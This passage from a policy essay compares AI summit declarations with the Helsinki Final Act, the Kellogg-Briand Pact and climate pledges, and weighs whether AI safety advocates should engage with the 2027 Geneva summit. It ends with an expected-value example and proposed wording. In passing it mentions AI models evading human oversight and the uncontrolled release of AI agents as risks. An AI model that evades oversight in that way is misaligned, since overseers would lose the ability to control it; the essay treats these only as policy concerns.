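| Limits on weapons | None | None | 20,000 tanks for each alliance, and limits on four other types |

The agreements that followed Helsinki are the best historical support for the channel view, because each used a forum and some practical experience from the previous one. In 1987, for example, American inspectors watched a Soviet exercise near Minsk under the Stockholm rules, three years before NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe.

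But much depended on Gorbachev, who accepted inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had resisted and announced large troop cuts in December 1988. Regular meetings were not enough, since the two alliances had been discussing troop reductions in separate talks in Vienna since 1973 and had achieved almost nothing. The limits also did not last. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023.

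The closest AI equivalent to the Helsinki notices is the US–China incident channel of September 2026. The Helsinki provisions were more complete from the start, because governments specified how many troops triggered a notice, how early to give it and what to include. Washington and Beijing have not publicly settled such details.

### The conditions for leverage

Four conditions helped people use these agreements as leverage: the wording was specific enough to show that a government had broken it, governments had scheduled a review, people in the accused country invoked the text, and its government minded being called inconsistent. Helsinki eventually met all four. The Kellogg-Briand Pact met fewer, which may be why it had little effect until its supporters had military power behind them.

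| Condition | Kellogg-Briand | Helsinki | AI summit declarations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific wording | Clear ban, but no definition of war | Detailed on family visits, travel and manoeuvres | Detailed on some risks at Seoul, but vague on what governments must do |
| Scheduled review | None | Belgrade, then Madrid and Vienna | Regular summits, but no formal review of earlier promises |
| People at home who invoke the text | Mainly American officials and lawyers | Moscow Helsinki Group, Charter 77 and others | Active campaigners, but few known attempts to use the texts against a policy |
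| A government that minds the charge | Not Japan or Germany in the 1930s | The Soviet Union, especially under Gorbachev | Britain to some extent; the United States little since 2025; China mainly abroad |

The AI declarations do not fully meet any of the four. The lack of review is the most surprising gap, because the summits already provide meetings where governments could review earlier commitments. In Paris, governments removed a promise to monitor those commitments. The governments at Helsinki, by contrast, put a discussion of their commitments on the agenda of the next meeting.

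Unlike Orlov, campaigners in democracies can publish freely, question ministers through legislators and sometimes go to court, as climate campaigners have done. But a Soviet dissident could quote a promise that applied to a particular family's application to emigrate. Governments never promised at a summit to restrain their own AI programmes, so a campaigner against a new data centre or subsidy has no similar promise to quote.

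The last condition may be the hardest to meet. Soviet leaders wanted to keep what they had gained at Helsinki, above all acceptance of the frontiers, so they could not easily disown the rest of the text. No government at the AI summits has received anything comparable for promising restraint. The United States refused to sign in Paris, signed a weaker text a year later and lost little by either choice. A government that would lose nothing by abandoning an agreement can more easily ignore the charge of inconsistency.

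Both precedents also took a long time. Seventeen years passed between the Kellogg-Briand Pact and the Nuremberg trial, and fifteen between the Final Act and the treaty limiting conventional forces. If limits on frontier AI took as long after Bletchley as that treaty took after the Final Act, they would arrive in 2038.

### Declarations that nobody remembers

Kellogg-Briand and Helsinki are famous partly because people later used them as leverage. Governments have issued many other declarations that officials filed away and historians had no reason to study. Choosing precedents from the ones people remember therefore makes weak agreements look more useful than they usually are.

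Even in the Helsinki Final Act, the most successful text of this kind, people could use only some of the promises as leverage. The signatories also said they were convinced of the need for steps towards "general and complete disarmament" under strict international control, and they repeated the idea in more than one section. It was at least as ambitious as the promises on family visits, but no monitoring group became famous for holding the signatories to it, and no government came close to carrying it out.

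A better estimate would start with every non-binding declaration that governments issued in a given period, regardless of outcome, and count how many later helped to change a policy. Researchers would also have to judge whether each policy would have changed anyway, which they still disagree about for both Kellogg-Briand and Helsinki.

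## Climate pledges made while fossil-fuel production grew

Climate summits are a fairer sample than two famous agreements, because researchers have tracked the promises from year to year, before knowing which ones would matter. Governments have held UN climate summits almost every year since 1995. They have promised to limit warming while planning to produce more of the fuels that cause most of it, and critics suspect something similar of the AI summits.

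### Wording on fossil fuels, from Paris to Antalya

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments agreed to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. The treaty does not mention coal, oil or gas, the main causes of that warming. In Glasgow in 2021, governments called for a "phasedown" of coal power from plants that do not capture their emissions, after India and China objected to "phase-out" at the last minute. In Dubai in 2023, eight years after Paris, they extended the call to oil and gas, asking countries to contribute to "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems".

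The wording stopped getting stronger at Belém in November 2025. More than 80 countries wanted a roadmap for carrying out the Dubai promise, but the main decision did not mention fossil fuels. Brazil, the host, wrote a voluntary roadmap and published it a year later. It describes the transition as "urgent, inevitable and, yet, possible" (Dunne, 2026, *What is in the global ‘roadmap’ for transitioning away from fossil fuels?*).

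In Antalya in November 2026, governments failed to agree on a main decision. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reported that the European Union, Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the draft in the final hours. Das's *COP31* (2026) reported that the draft included a target for electrification and support for carbon capture, but no explicit commitment to move away from fossil fuels. Governments did settle 36 other agenda items, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. Outside the negotiations, about 80 countries pledged that electricity would supply 35 per cent of the world's final energy use by 2035.

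Observers disagree about who was to blame. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) describes a small group of countries blocking language on fossil fuels and a larger group refusing to accept a text without it. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union. Citing unnamed sources, they report that groups with more than 100 developing countries did not support including Brazil's roadmap. Both accounts could be right, because a government might accept the Dubai phrase and still object to the roadmap.

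In Antalya, some governments treated the Dubai wording as a minimum and preferred no text to a weaker one. This is good evidence for the channel view, since a non-binding promise from three years earlier gave negotiators a position to defend. But climate talks work by consensus, so defending that position left them without a main decision. No comparable refusal has occurred at an AI summit. Governments removed the word "risk" from the New Delhi declaration, and more of them signed it than any earlier text.

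Rich countries' own conduct also weakened their case. According to Chatterjee and Kung, one developing country complained that the European Union had turned to Africa for gas and that rich countries were making fossil-fuel deals at the summit. A government that asks others to limit frontier AI while subsidizing its own developers can expect a similar complaint.

### What governments plan to produce

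The Production Gap Report, which several research organizations publish together, compares governments' plans with their climate goals. It compares the total coal, oil and gas that governments plan or expect to produce with modelled pathways that keep warming to a given level. The 2025 edition covers 20 countries that account for more than 80 per cent of world production, according to Mongabay's *World’s top fossil fuel producers set to grow despite Paris targets* (2025).

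Governments' planned fossil-fuel production for 2030 was 120 per cent above the 1.5°C pathway and 77 per cent above the 2°C pathway, according to a press release for the Production Gap Report (2025). In the 2023 edition the figures were 110 and 69 per cent, so governments' plans had moved further from both goals in the two years around the Dubai promise. The full *2025 Report* puts planned coal production at six times the level in the 1.5°C pathway, gas at 92 per cent above it and oil at 31 per cent above it.

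Governments' fossil-fuel production plans also exceed what their own climate pledges imply, by 35 per cent in 2030 and 141 per cent in 2050. This comparison is more damaging than the one with 1.5°C, because governments can dispute a scientific pathway more easily than their own pledges. Seventeen of the 20 countries planned to increase production of at least one fuel by 2030, according to CarbonCopy's *Nations to produce 120% more fossil fuels in 2030 than needed*. Six were working on production scenarios that fit their net-zero targets, up from four in 2023.

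The researchers note that under current policies, demand for coal, oil and gas should peak before 2030. If it does, exporters cannot all sell what they plan to produce, and some may be counting on their rivals to cut back first. Actual production will probably fall short of the plans, though not necessarily by enough. *Existing Fossil Fuels Threaten Pollution 7x the 1.5°C Carbon Budget* (2026), by the campaign group Oil Change International, calculates that projects already operating would cause nearly seven times the emissions that the 1.5°C limit still allows.

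### Hosts that expanded their own output

Several host governments expanded fossil-fuel production around the time of their climate summits. Britain approved the Jackdaw gas field in the North Sea in June 2022, while it still held the presidency of the Glasgow talks. The United Arab Emirates chose Sultan Al Jaber, the head of its state oil company, to preside in Dubai. A year before the summit, the company had moved up its target date for reaching a capacity of five million barrels a day to 2027. Azerbaijan hosted the 2024 summit after agreeing to double its gas exports to the European Union by 2027, and its president, Ilham Aliyev, told delegates that oil and gas were a gift of God.

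Three weeks before the COP30 climate summit in Belém, Brazil's environmental agency allowed state-controlled Petrobras to drill an exploratory well off the mouth of the Amazon. In September 2025, while bidding to host COP31, Australia approved an extension of the North West Shelf gas project to 2070. COP31 went to Antalya, but Australia ran the negotiations there.

These governments had commercial reasons to expand production and would probably have done so without a summit. Hosting may have made expansion more awkward, since campaigners and journalists used each summit to publicize the host's plans. The United Arab Emirates presided over the talks that produced the strongest wording on fossil fuels governments have agreed, even though it was expanding its own oil production. Al Jaber could accept that wording fairly easily because it set no date or quantity for any country.

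### Lower projections of warming

The best evidence that climate pledges achieved something comes from the annual Emissions Gap Report of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). *UNEP* (Tandon and Keating, 2025), a summary of the 2025 edition, reports that government policies pointed to warming of "just below 4C" this century when the Paris Agreement was adopted. Current policies point to 2.8°C, more than a degree less. Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections* uses a starting point of 3 to 3.5°C, which would make the improvement 0.7°C at most. That range probably reflects governments' 2015 pledges rather than the policies they had in place.

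Most of the progress was made several years ago. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), an independent assessment, finds that climate action has essentially stalled for five years. The table compares its projections with UNEP's, but small differences mean little because the two use different methods.

| If governments... | UNEP, 2025 | UNEP, 2026 | Climate Action Tracker, 2026 |
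|---|---|---|---|
| continue current policies | 2.8°C | 2.8°C | 2.7°C |
| meet their pledges for 2030 and 2035 | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |
| also meet their long-term net-zero targets | 1.9°C | 2.1°C | 1.9°C |

UNEP's projections for pledges got worse in 2026 because the United States left the Paris Agreement and researchers revised their estimates of past emissions, according to Renewable Matter's *Emissions Gap Report 2026* (2026). UNEP's measured gap for 2035 still shrank, but Rogelj (2026), who contributed to the report, warned that this was not a sign of progress, because earlier 1.5°C pathways had become unattainable and UNEP now measures against a less demanding one.

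It is hard to establish how much of the improvement since 2015 is due to policy. UNEP reviewed more than 220 evaluations of climate policies, according to EconoTimes' *UNEP Finds Electricity Policies Cut Emissions 9% as Pledges Lag* (2026). Electricity policies cut the sector's emissions by an average of 9 per cent compared with what they would otherwise have been, and economic measures such as carbon taxes cut emissions by 5 to 13 per cent in the sectors studied. These results show that some policies work, but they cover particular countries, sectors and periods, so they cannot be used to calculate policy's share of the fall in projected warming.

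Cheaper technology clearly accounts for part of the growth in clean energy. Solar power has spread seven times faster than forecasters expected in 2015, according to Renewable Matter. According to the Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026), their cost advantage over fossil fuels increasingly drives the growth of clean technologies. But subsidies in Germany, China and elsewhere helped make solar panels cheap, so policy and technology are not really separate causes.

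An effective policy also doesn't prove that a summit pledge was effective, since a government may tax carbon for its own reasons. UNEP calls the Paris Agreement "pivotal". Igini (2025), in *Countries’ Climate Pledges Put World on Track for 12% Reduction in Emissions*, reports a UN estimate that emissions in 2035 would be 20 to 48 per cent higher than in 2019 without the agreement, whereas countries' pledges imply a 12 per cent cut. This comparison overstates the agreement's effect because it sets pledges that governments may not keep against a world in which much else would also have changed, including the price of solar panels.

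### Using pledges in court

In December 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the Netherlands to cut its emissions to at least 25 per cent below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The campaign group Urgenda had brought the case. The judges based the state's duty on the European Convention on Human Rights, a binding treaty that does not mention the climate. To decide how large a cut the duty required, they used the range of 25 to 40 per cent that scientists had given for rich countries and that governments had repeatedly endorsed in non-binding decisions at climate summits. Dutch emissions fell by about the required amount, partly because of the pandemic.

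The International Court of Justice made similar use of summit texts in its advisory opinion of July 2025. In the Paris Agreement, governments had made the 1.5°C limit a secondary goal to pursue. The judges found that it had become the treaty's "primary temperature goal", partly because governments had committed to it more firmly in Glasgow and Dubai. They also said a state might break international law by failing to protect the climate from fossil-fuel emissions, including by granting exploration licences and subsidies. Advisory opinions do not bind governments, but campaigners and smaller states can use them. Colombia later announced an international conference on phasing out fossil fuels, according to NationofChange's *Report warns governments plan double fossil fuel extraction allowed under 1.5°C* (2025).

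These two cases are the clearest examples so far of what the channel view predicts, because judges used vague or non-binding wording years later to demand more of governments. In both cases, though, the judges had a binding treaty to apply.

Winning in court may also change little. In January 2025 a Scottish court overturned the approval of the Jackdaw gas field because officials had not considered the emissions from burning its gas. EconoTimes reported that the British government approved the field again in October 2026, despite finding a significant environmental impact. The case depended on environmental assessment law, which required the government to consider the emissions but not to prevent them.

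### Whether pledging makes expansion easier

The production figures show that governments expanded production while making climate pledges, but not that the pledges reduced opposition to the expansion. Comparing countries that joined the Paris Agreement with those that didn't is of little help, because nearly all of them joined.

Experiments on public opinion come closer to testing the mechanism. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019), in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*, asked people about a carbon tax with and without the option of a "nudge", such as enrolling households in green electricity plans by default. Across six experiments, offering the nudge reduced support for the tax. The effect disappeared when the researchers told participants how little the nudge would achieve. This supports the idea that an easy measure can weaken support for a costly one, but only if people expect the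 easy measure to work. A declaration that newspapers describe as empty should therefore do less to reduce public pressure on governments. The experiments tested policies rather than international promises, and none measured whether people became more tolerant of new oil fields.

Another experiment supports the channel view. In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance with International Agreements*, Tingley and Tomz (2022) told Americans that foreign countries had criticized the United States over its Paris commitments. The criticism increased support for keeping the commitments, although the government could reduce the effect by responding. So a pledge can give critics an argument that persuades voters, at least in a survey.

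Global emissions trends do not settle whether climate pledges made fossil-fuel expansion easier. Emissions grew by 1.7 per cent a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8 per cent a year afterwards, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). If pledges had made expansion much easier, emissions growth would more likely have sped up than slowed. But cheaper technology could have hidden a smaller effect, and planned fossil-fuel production did increase after the Dubai summit.

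The reflection view also has support. Rogelj points out that countries on course to meet their pledges typically set targets much weaker than their current trends. Meeting such a target proves little, as with the easier music in Downs and colleagues' example. The OECD reports that net-zero pledges written into binding law cover only 17.7 per cent of global emissions.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

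Climate negotiators have measurements that AI negotiators lack. UNEP put global emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes, plus or minus 5.5 billion, in the summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Governments also set national climate targets, which they must renew every five years, so researchers can calculate and publish how far a country is from its promise. For frontier AI, researchers could estimate a country's computing power from its chips and data centres, but governments have never agreed how much would be too much. Without an agreed limit, researchers cannot calculate a production gap for AI, and governments can keep signing declarations without visibly failing to meet them.

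The climate court cases apply only partly to AI. A European campaigner could argue that the European Convention on Human Rights also requires states to protect people from dangerous AI. But no summit text contains an equivalent of the 25 per cent emissions cut, so judges would have to decide for themselves what protection means.

Speed is a more serious difference between climate and AI. UNEP estimates that another five years of emissions at today's level would raise peak warming by about 0.1°C, so a treaty that governments revisit every five years is slow but not absurd. AI developers, however, replace their best models within months. The climate summits took eight years after Paris to name their main problem in an agreed text. At that pace, the AI summits, which began at Bletchley in 2023, would name theirs in 2031.

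China's drive to dominate clean technology helped make solar panels and batteries cheap, which made it easier for other countries to use less coal. So far, frontier AI has no comparable substitute that would let countries give up the most dangerous systems without losing much. A race to build those systems is more like a race to drill for oil than a race to make solar panels. The fall in projected warming is therefore a poor reason to expect AI declarations to work out the same way, since much of that fall came from clean technology.

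International agreement should be easier to reach on AI than on climate in one respect, because it could involve fewer governments. A climate decision needs the consent of nearly 200 governments, and a small group can block it, as happened in Antalya. The United States and China have most of the computing power, so they could agree on a meaningful limit on frontier AI between themselves. However, their agreement would not survive if either country left. When the United States withdrew from the Paris Agreement, UNEP's projections worsened by a fraction of a degree and the other members carried on.

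## Whether AI safety advocates should work on summit diplomacy

AI safety advocates, meaning the researchers and campaign groups that want governments to limit frontier AI because of its severe risks, have had four summits to work on, compared with about 30 for climate campaigners. Many of them also expect to have much less time. They have to decide how to divide their time in the six months before the Geneva summit between its declaration and work on a treaty or domestic laws.

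### What advocates are asking for

Some want to improve the summits from within. Velasco and colleagues proposed that countries bid to host and the leading AI countries vote on the bids. The previous, current and next hosts would form a "troika" to plan several years ahead. The main AI companies would join the core discussions, possibly as observers. Above all, they wanted the series to keep its focus on advanced AI, because no other forum was dedicated to it.

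The Global Network Initiative has focused on who takes part in the summits. In May 2026 it helped run an online workshop with Swiss officials, where more than 65 participants discussed the Geneva summit. They asked for paid travel and help with visas, a formal role in setting the agenda, and a public register with a named owner and a timeline for each commitment.

The Future of Life Institute criticized the declarations in both Paris and New Delhi but stayed involved in the summits. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt training of the most powerful models, has held street protests timed to the summits. Geneva has its own tradition of summit protest, and critics of the G7 met there in June 2026 to discuss AI and inequality, according to Swissinfo's *Geneva G7 counter-summit debates perils of AI* (2026).

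Others would rather not wait for the United States and China. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) summarizes 55 written submissions and an April roundtable held to advise the Swiss government. Participants thought that coalitions of willing states could make progress on some subjects, but that military and security questions depended on the major powers.

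The best-known campaign for a direct agreement is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organizations have signed it. They want governments to agree by the end of 2026 to ban certain uses of AI and certain behaviors by AI systems, with "robust enforcement mechanisms".

Finally, advocates can work on domestic law. MacCarthy (2026) combines this with diplomacy in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*. He wants independent auditors to check models for cyberattack, bioweapon and loss-of-control risks before release, as several American state laws and a draft federal bill propose in some form. The United States and China could meanwhile compare their methods.

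Many people support several of these approaches at once. PauseAI signed the red-lines call, as did Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote California's AI safety legislation, and Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the memo on reforming the summits. A group can support a treaty in public and still send someone to Geneva, so for most groups the practical question is how to divide their staff time.

### The alternatives to a summit text

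If governments reached a red-lines agreement, it would do far more than a declaration. The campaign offers examples, such as bans on AI launching nuclear weapons and on the uncontrolled release of AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. But it doesn't endorse any particular red line, and it leaves the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats.

This openness helps explain the range of signatories, which includes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Chinese developer Z.ai. Under its former name, Zhipu, Z.ai promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework, but it had not done so by late 2025. A company can sign the call without knowing which of its own projects a red line would stop, so signing may commit it to as little as signing a declaration would.

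Scientists have been more specific. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, would require developers to prove that their systems will not cross its red lines. It also calls for developers and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

The campaign's deadline is less than four weeks away. The United States and China have so far agreed only on a principle about humans in military decisions and a warning channel whose rules they have not published. Missing the deadline would suggest that directly pursuing a binding agreement is no quicker than working through summits, but it would not make the campaign a failure, since treaties usually take longer.

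The campaigners also cite the Seoul summit as proof that major AI companies accept the need for red lines, and they want an agreement to "build upon and enforce" existing voluntary commitments. People outside government are using a summit promise to ask for something stronger, which modestly supports the channel view, but no government has yet accepted their argument.

A coalition of willing states could agree on more, but it would lack the two countries with most of the computing power. One possible core is the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of about 40 governments that Switzerland chairs this year. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible for the summit, spoke for the group at the UN dialogue in July. La Télé reported that he emphasized surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions as threats, so advocates would have to persuade even this group to take up loss of control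 over AI.

Domestic law has the best record so far, since California can already fine a company for ignoring its own safety framework. MacCarthy proposes regulating distribution to answer the usual objection that a national law holds back domestic developers while foreign ones carry on. Cloud providers and platforms such as Hugging Face could host a foreign open model only if it had passed the same safety tests as American ones. This would make a dangerous Chinese model harder to sell or download in the United States, though it would not stop a Chinese company from building one. Other large markets could do the same without a treaty.

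### What advocates gain by taking part

The strongest reason to take part is that governments settle the wording before the summit opens. An advocate who arrives in Geneva on 21 June will be too late to change the declaration, but one who has spent the spring with officials might get a sentence added or keep one from being removed. Swiss officials are asking for suggestions. Thomas Schneider, the ambassador who handles international relations at BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, told delegates in *From New Delhi to Geneva* (2026) that many governments and other groups were already sending him ideas and that these were "very welcome".

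Access to summit organizers does not guarantee influence over the summits. Velasco and colleagues were about as well connected as outsiders can be, and had consulted people who organized earlier summits. Governments still widened the agenda in Paris and dropped severe risks altogether in New Delhi. The memo appeared only weeks before Paris, so that summit is a poor test, but India had a year to consider the advice. One of the memo's smaller ideas has fared better. Swiss officials wrote in 2025 that past, current and future hosts had begun to work together as an informal troika, although this may have happened without the memo.

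By taking part, safety advocates also keep companies from being the only outsiders present. The 42 people at the Zurich roundtable included staff of Nvidia and Amazon Web Services, but nobody from the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI or PauseAI. The organizers then recommended prioritizing trusted infrastructure, practical governance tools, AI literacy, human rights, and help for smaller states, but not severe risks from frontier AI. Nothing suggests that the companies kept the subject out, and most of those present were Swiss academics, entrepreneurs and officials with other interests. But severe risks are easily left out when nobody attends to argue for including them.

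Companies often get their way on the main decisions through governments, whoever attends a roundtable. Attendance is more likely to matter for a single clause on incident reporting, which a minister may accept or reject on the advice of one official.

Safety advocates would also have to compete with other campaigners. In the Global Network Initiative's workshop, all five regional groups put human rights first, and participants wanted more attention to present harms such as biometric surveillance and the energy used by data centres. They did not reject work on frontier risks, but noted that many earlier processes had focused on those risks. The two camps could still cooperate on a register of commitments, which would be equally useful for checking promises on surveillance and on model testing.

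### What taking part costs

Advocates who attend may make the summit look more serious about safety than it is, because a host can point to a well-known critic on a panel as evidence that it listens. The Swiss government has given advocates some reason to worry about this. Federal Councillor Albert Rösti said the summit's most important goal was to show that Switzerland is the best place to invest in AI, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026).

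A safety group can attend a summit without endorsing anything and publish its objections the same day. Ministers have also rarely cited the declarations when defending competitive policies, so there is little sign that the summits make those policies much more credible. Attending probably does some harm, but only a little, and the harm would grow if a prominent safety group publicly praised a weak text.

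Exhaustion is a more serious problem. Latin American participants in the May workshop complained of "summit proliferation", the growing number of overlapping meetings on AI governance. Visa refusals and travel costs keep out many of the groups that know most about AI's effects in poorer countries. Paid travel would help, but a small team would still spend weeks reading drafts and answering consultations. Groups could share that work by sending one delegation with one short list of demands.

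The last objection is that each weak declaration makes the next one weaker, since officials start from the latest version. Staying away would not prevent this, because governments would write the text regardless. To stop a bad declaration, advocates need a government willing to refuse it, as the European Union and others refused the draft climate decision in Antalya. No government has yet refused an AI summit declaration for neglecting severe risks. Britain came closest in Paris, with its complaint about national security. Persuading even one or two countries to insist on a minimum standard may be a better use of advocates' time than editing the draft.

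### A worked example

Taking part in summit diplomacy is worthwhile for a group if the chance of adding usable wording, multiplied by the later value of that wording, outweighs the effort plus any credibility the group lends to governments that are racing to develop AI.

These numbers are illustrative. Suppose a group would spend 12 staff-months on Geneva, and its presence would do harm equivalent to losing another 4, for a total of 16. It has a 5 per cent chance of adding wording that would otherwise be missing. If it succeeds, the wording has a 10 per cent chance of later helping someone win a real limit on frontier AI. The group values that limit as highly as 4,000 staff-months of its work on domestic law.

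The later value of the wording is 10 per cent of 4,000, or 400 months. With a 5 per cent chance of getting it into the text, the expected gain is 20 months, 4 more than taking part would require. The group should therefore take part, but only by a small margin. The table shows the effect of changing each estimate while holding the others fixed.

| Estimate | Starting figure | Range tried | Net gain at the low end | Net gain at the high end |
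|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff-months spent | 12 | 6 to 24 | +10 | −8 |
| Harm from lending credibility | 4 | 0 to 12 | +8 | −4 |
| Chance of adding usable wording | 5% | 2% to 10% | −8 | +24 |
| Chance that someone uses it later | 10% | 1% to 30% | −14 | +44 |

The answer depends mainly on how likely the wording is to be used later. With the other figures unchanged, taking part is worthwhile only if that chance is above 8 per cent. A group can estimate its own time fairly well and can learn from past summits how often outsiders change a text, but it has almost no evidence about later use. Someone who thinks of Helsinki will choose a figure near the top of the range, while someone who thinks of forgotten declarations will choose one near the bottom. Much of the disagreement about summit diplomacy is over this estimate, which affects the result much more than arguments about complicity do.

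The high stakes of preventing a catastrophe do not by themselves favour summit diplomacy, because they are also a reason to work on a state law or a treaty campaign. Measuring everything in months of other work avoids the common mistake of assuming that, with stakes this high, even a tiny chance of influencing a summit justifies the effort.

One weakness of this calculation is that a proposal's chance of being accepted is linked to its chance of mattering later. Governments most readily accept wording that nobody will be able to use. A sentence in favour of safe AI might have a 50 per cent chance of getting into the text and a 0.1 per cent chance of mattering later, which makes it worth only 2 months in the example. A checkable promise with a 5 per cent chance of acceptance is worth ten times as much. Advocates who measure success by the number of accepted edits will therefore tend to propose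 the less valuable wording.

### The plans for Geneva

The Swiss government has chosen the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) sets out two priorities: using AI for prosperity and progress, and fostering its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The government also promises to leave room for new developments, which matters because one AI incident can change what governments are willing to discuss.

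Rösti's department for environment, transport, energy and communications leads the preparations, working with the foreign and economic departments. Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, coordinates the work as the government's delegate, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). She can propose initiatives and bring in senior figures, so she is an obvious person for advocates to approach. The government expects the main event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs and says that sponsors will not influence the agenda or the political outcomes.

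UVEK and EDA's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), an internal paper released under Switzerland's freedom of information law, contains the case that Rösti's department and the foreign ministry made for hosting the summit. Their first aim was to show off Swiss excellence in AI. They also wanted to protect Geneva's position as a home for international organizations and to act as a bridge-builder, because they feared that a growing AI race would divide the world into spheres of influence. So a government that worries about the race also wants to use the summit to compete for investment. Officials listed bridge-building alongside promoting Swiss AI, apparently without seeing a conflict.

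The two ministries proposed a meeting of ministers because security for heads of government would cost several million francs more. A ministers' meeting might suit safety advocates because, although it attracts less attention, ministers at Seoul wrote the most detailed safety text of the summit series.

Opinion in Switzerland is divided on how ambitious the 2027 Geneva summit should be. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace advised against making it "a universal treaty process" and recommended toolkits, pilot projects and a way to follow up on results. Many contributors were frustrated with declarations that nobody carries out. A commentary in Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland's vision for AI* expresses hope that Geneva will move the debate away from both "doom" and "blind acceleration", a shift that could make severe risks harder to raise.

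The most encouraging recent sign for safety advocates comes from the Swiss parliament. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of the National Council, argued in *Parldigi direkt* on 25 November (Andrey, 2026) that the Geneva summit must produce an international basis for dealing with extreme AI risks, like those that exist for nuclear energy and for banks whose failure would endanger the financial system. He also wants a Swiss institute to test models independently, because developers still do most of the testing themselves. He reports that members of every parliamentary group submitted motions for more ambition and money, and that the government, after hesitating, now recommends accepting them. That support gives advocates allies across Swiss politics, but it does not commit any other country to discussing extreme risks.

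### Wording that someone could use later

Of the four conditions that gave the Helsinki Final Act its leverage, drafters can supply only two, specific promises and a scheduled review.

Governments could begin by restating the dangers that ministers described at Seoul, including models that evade human oversight, and confirming that the Bletchley and Seoul texts still stand. Negotiators would then not have to argue about whether the New Delhi declaration had replaced those texts. But the Trump administration may resist repeating the Seoul wording, and China never endorsed it.

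A promise to report on testing would be easier to check than a promise to act "as appropriate". Governments could promise to tell the 2028 summit in the United Arab Emirates how many frontier models they had tested before release, who did the testing, and whether it included models that companies or ministries use only internally. They would not have to publish dangerous details or stop any project, but a journalist could find out which governments had failed to report.

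Incident reporting may be the most promising subject, because the United States and China have already agreed to warn each other of incidents but still need to define what counts as one. They could immediately use a shared definition with a time limit for giving notice, and other governments could adopt it too. Contributors to the Swiss consultation also proposed common formats for reporting incidents, so the idea would not look like a demand from safety campaigners alone. In the terms of the worked example, this wording is more likely than most to be used later, although it would not itself limit development.

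The review could consist of the public register that Global Network Initiative's participants wanted and a fixed agenda item at the next summit. This fits the plans of the host, Switzerland, whose officials told the workshop that they wanted more continuity in the series. But some governments would probably try to remove the review, as they did with monitoring in Paris.

Advocates have until about the middle of spring to get such proposals to the ministries that will negotiate. European officials began discussing drafts about four weeks before the Paris summit opened, and the equivalent date for Geneva is in late May 2027. If no government has taken up any of this wording by then, a small group would do better to spend its remaining months on domestic law.
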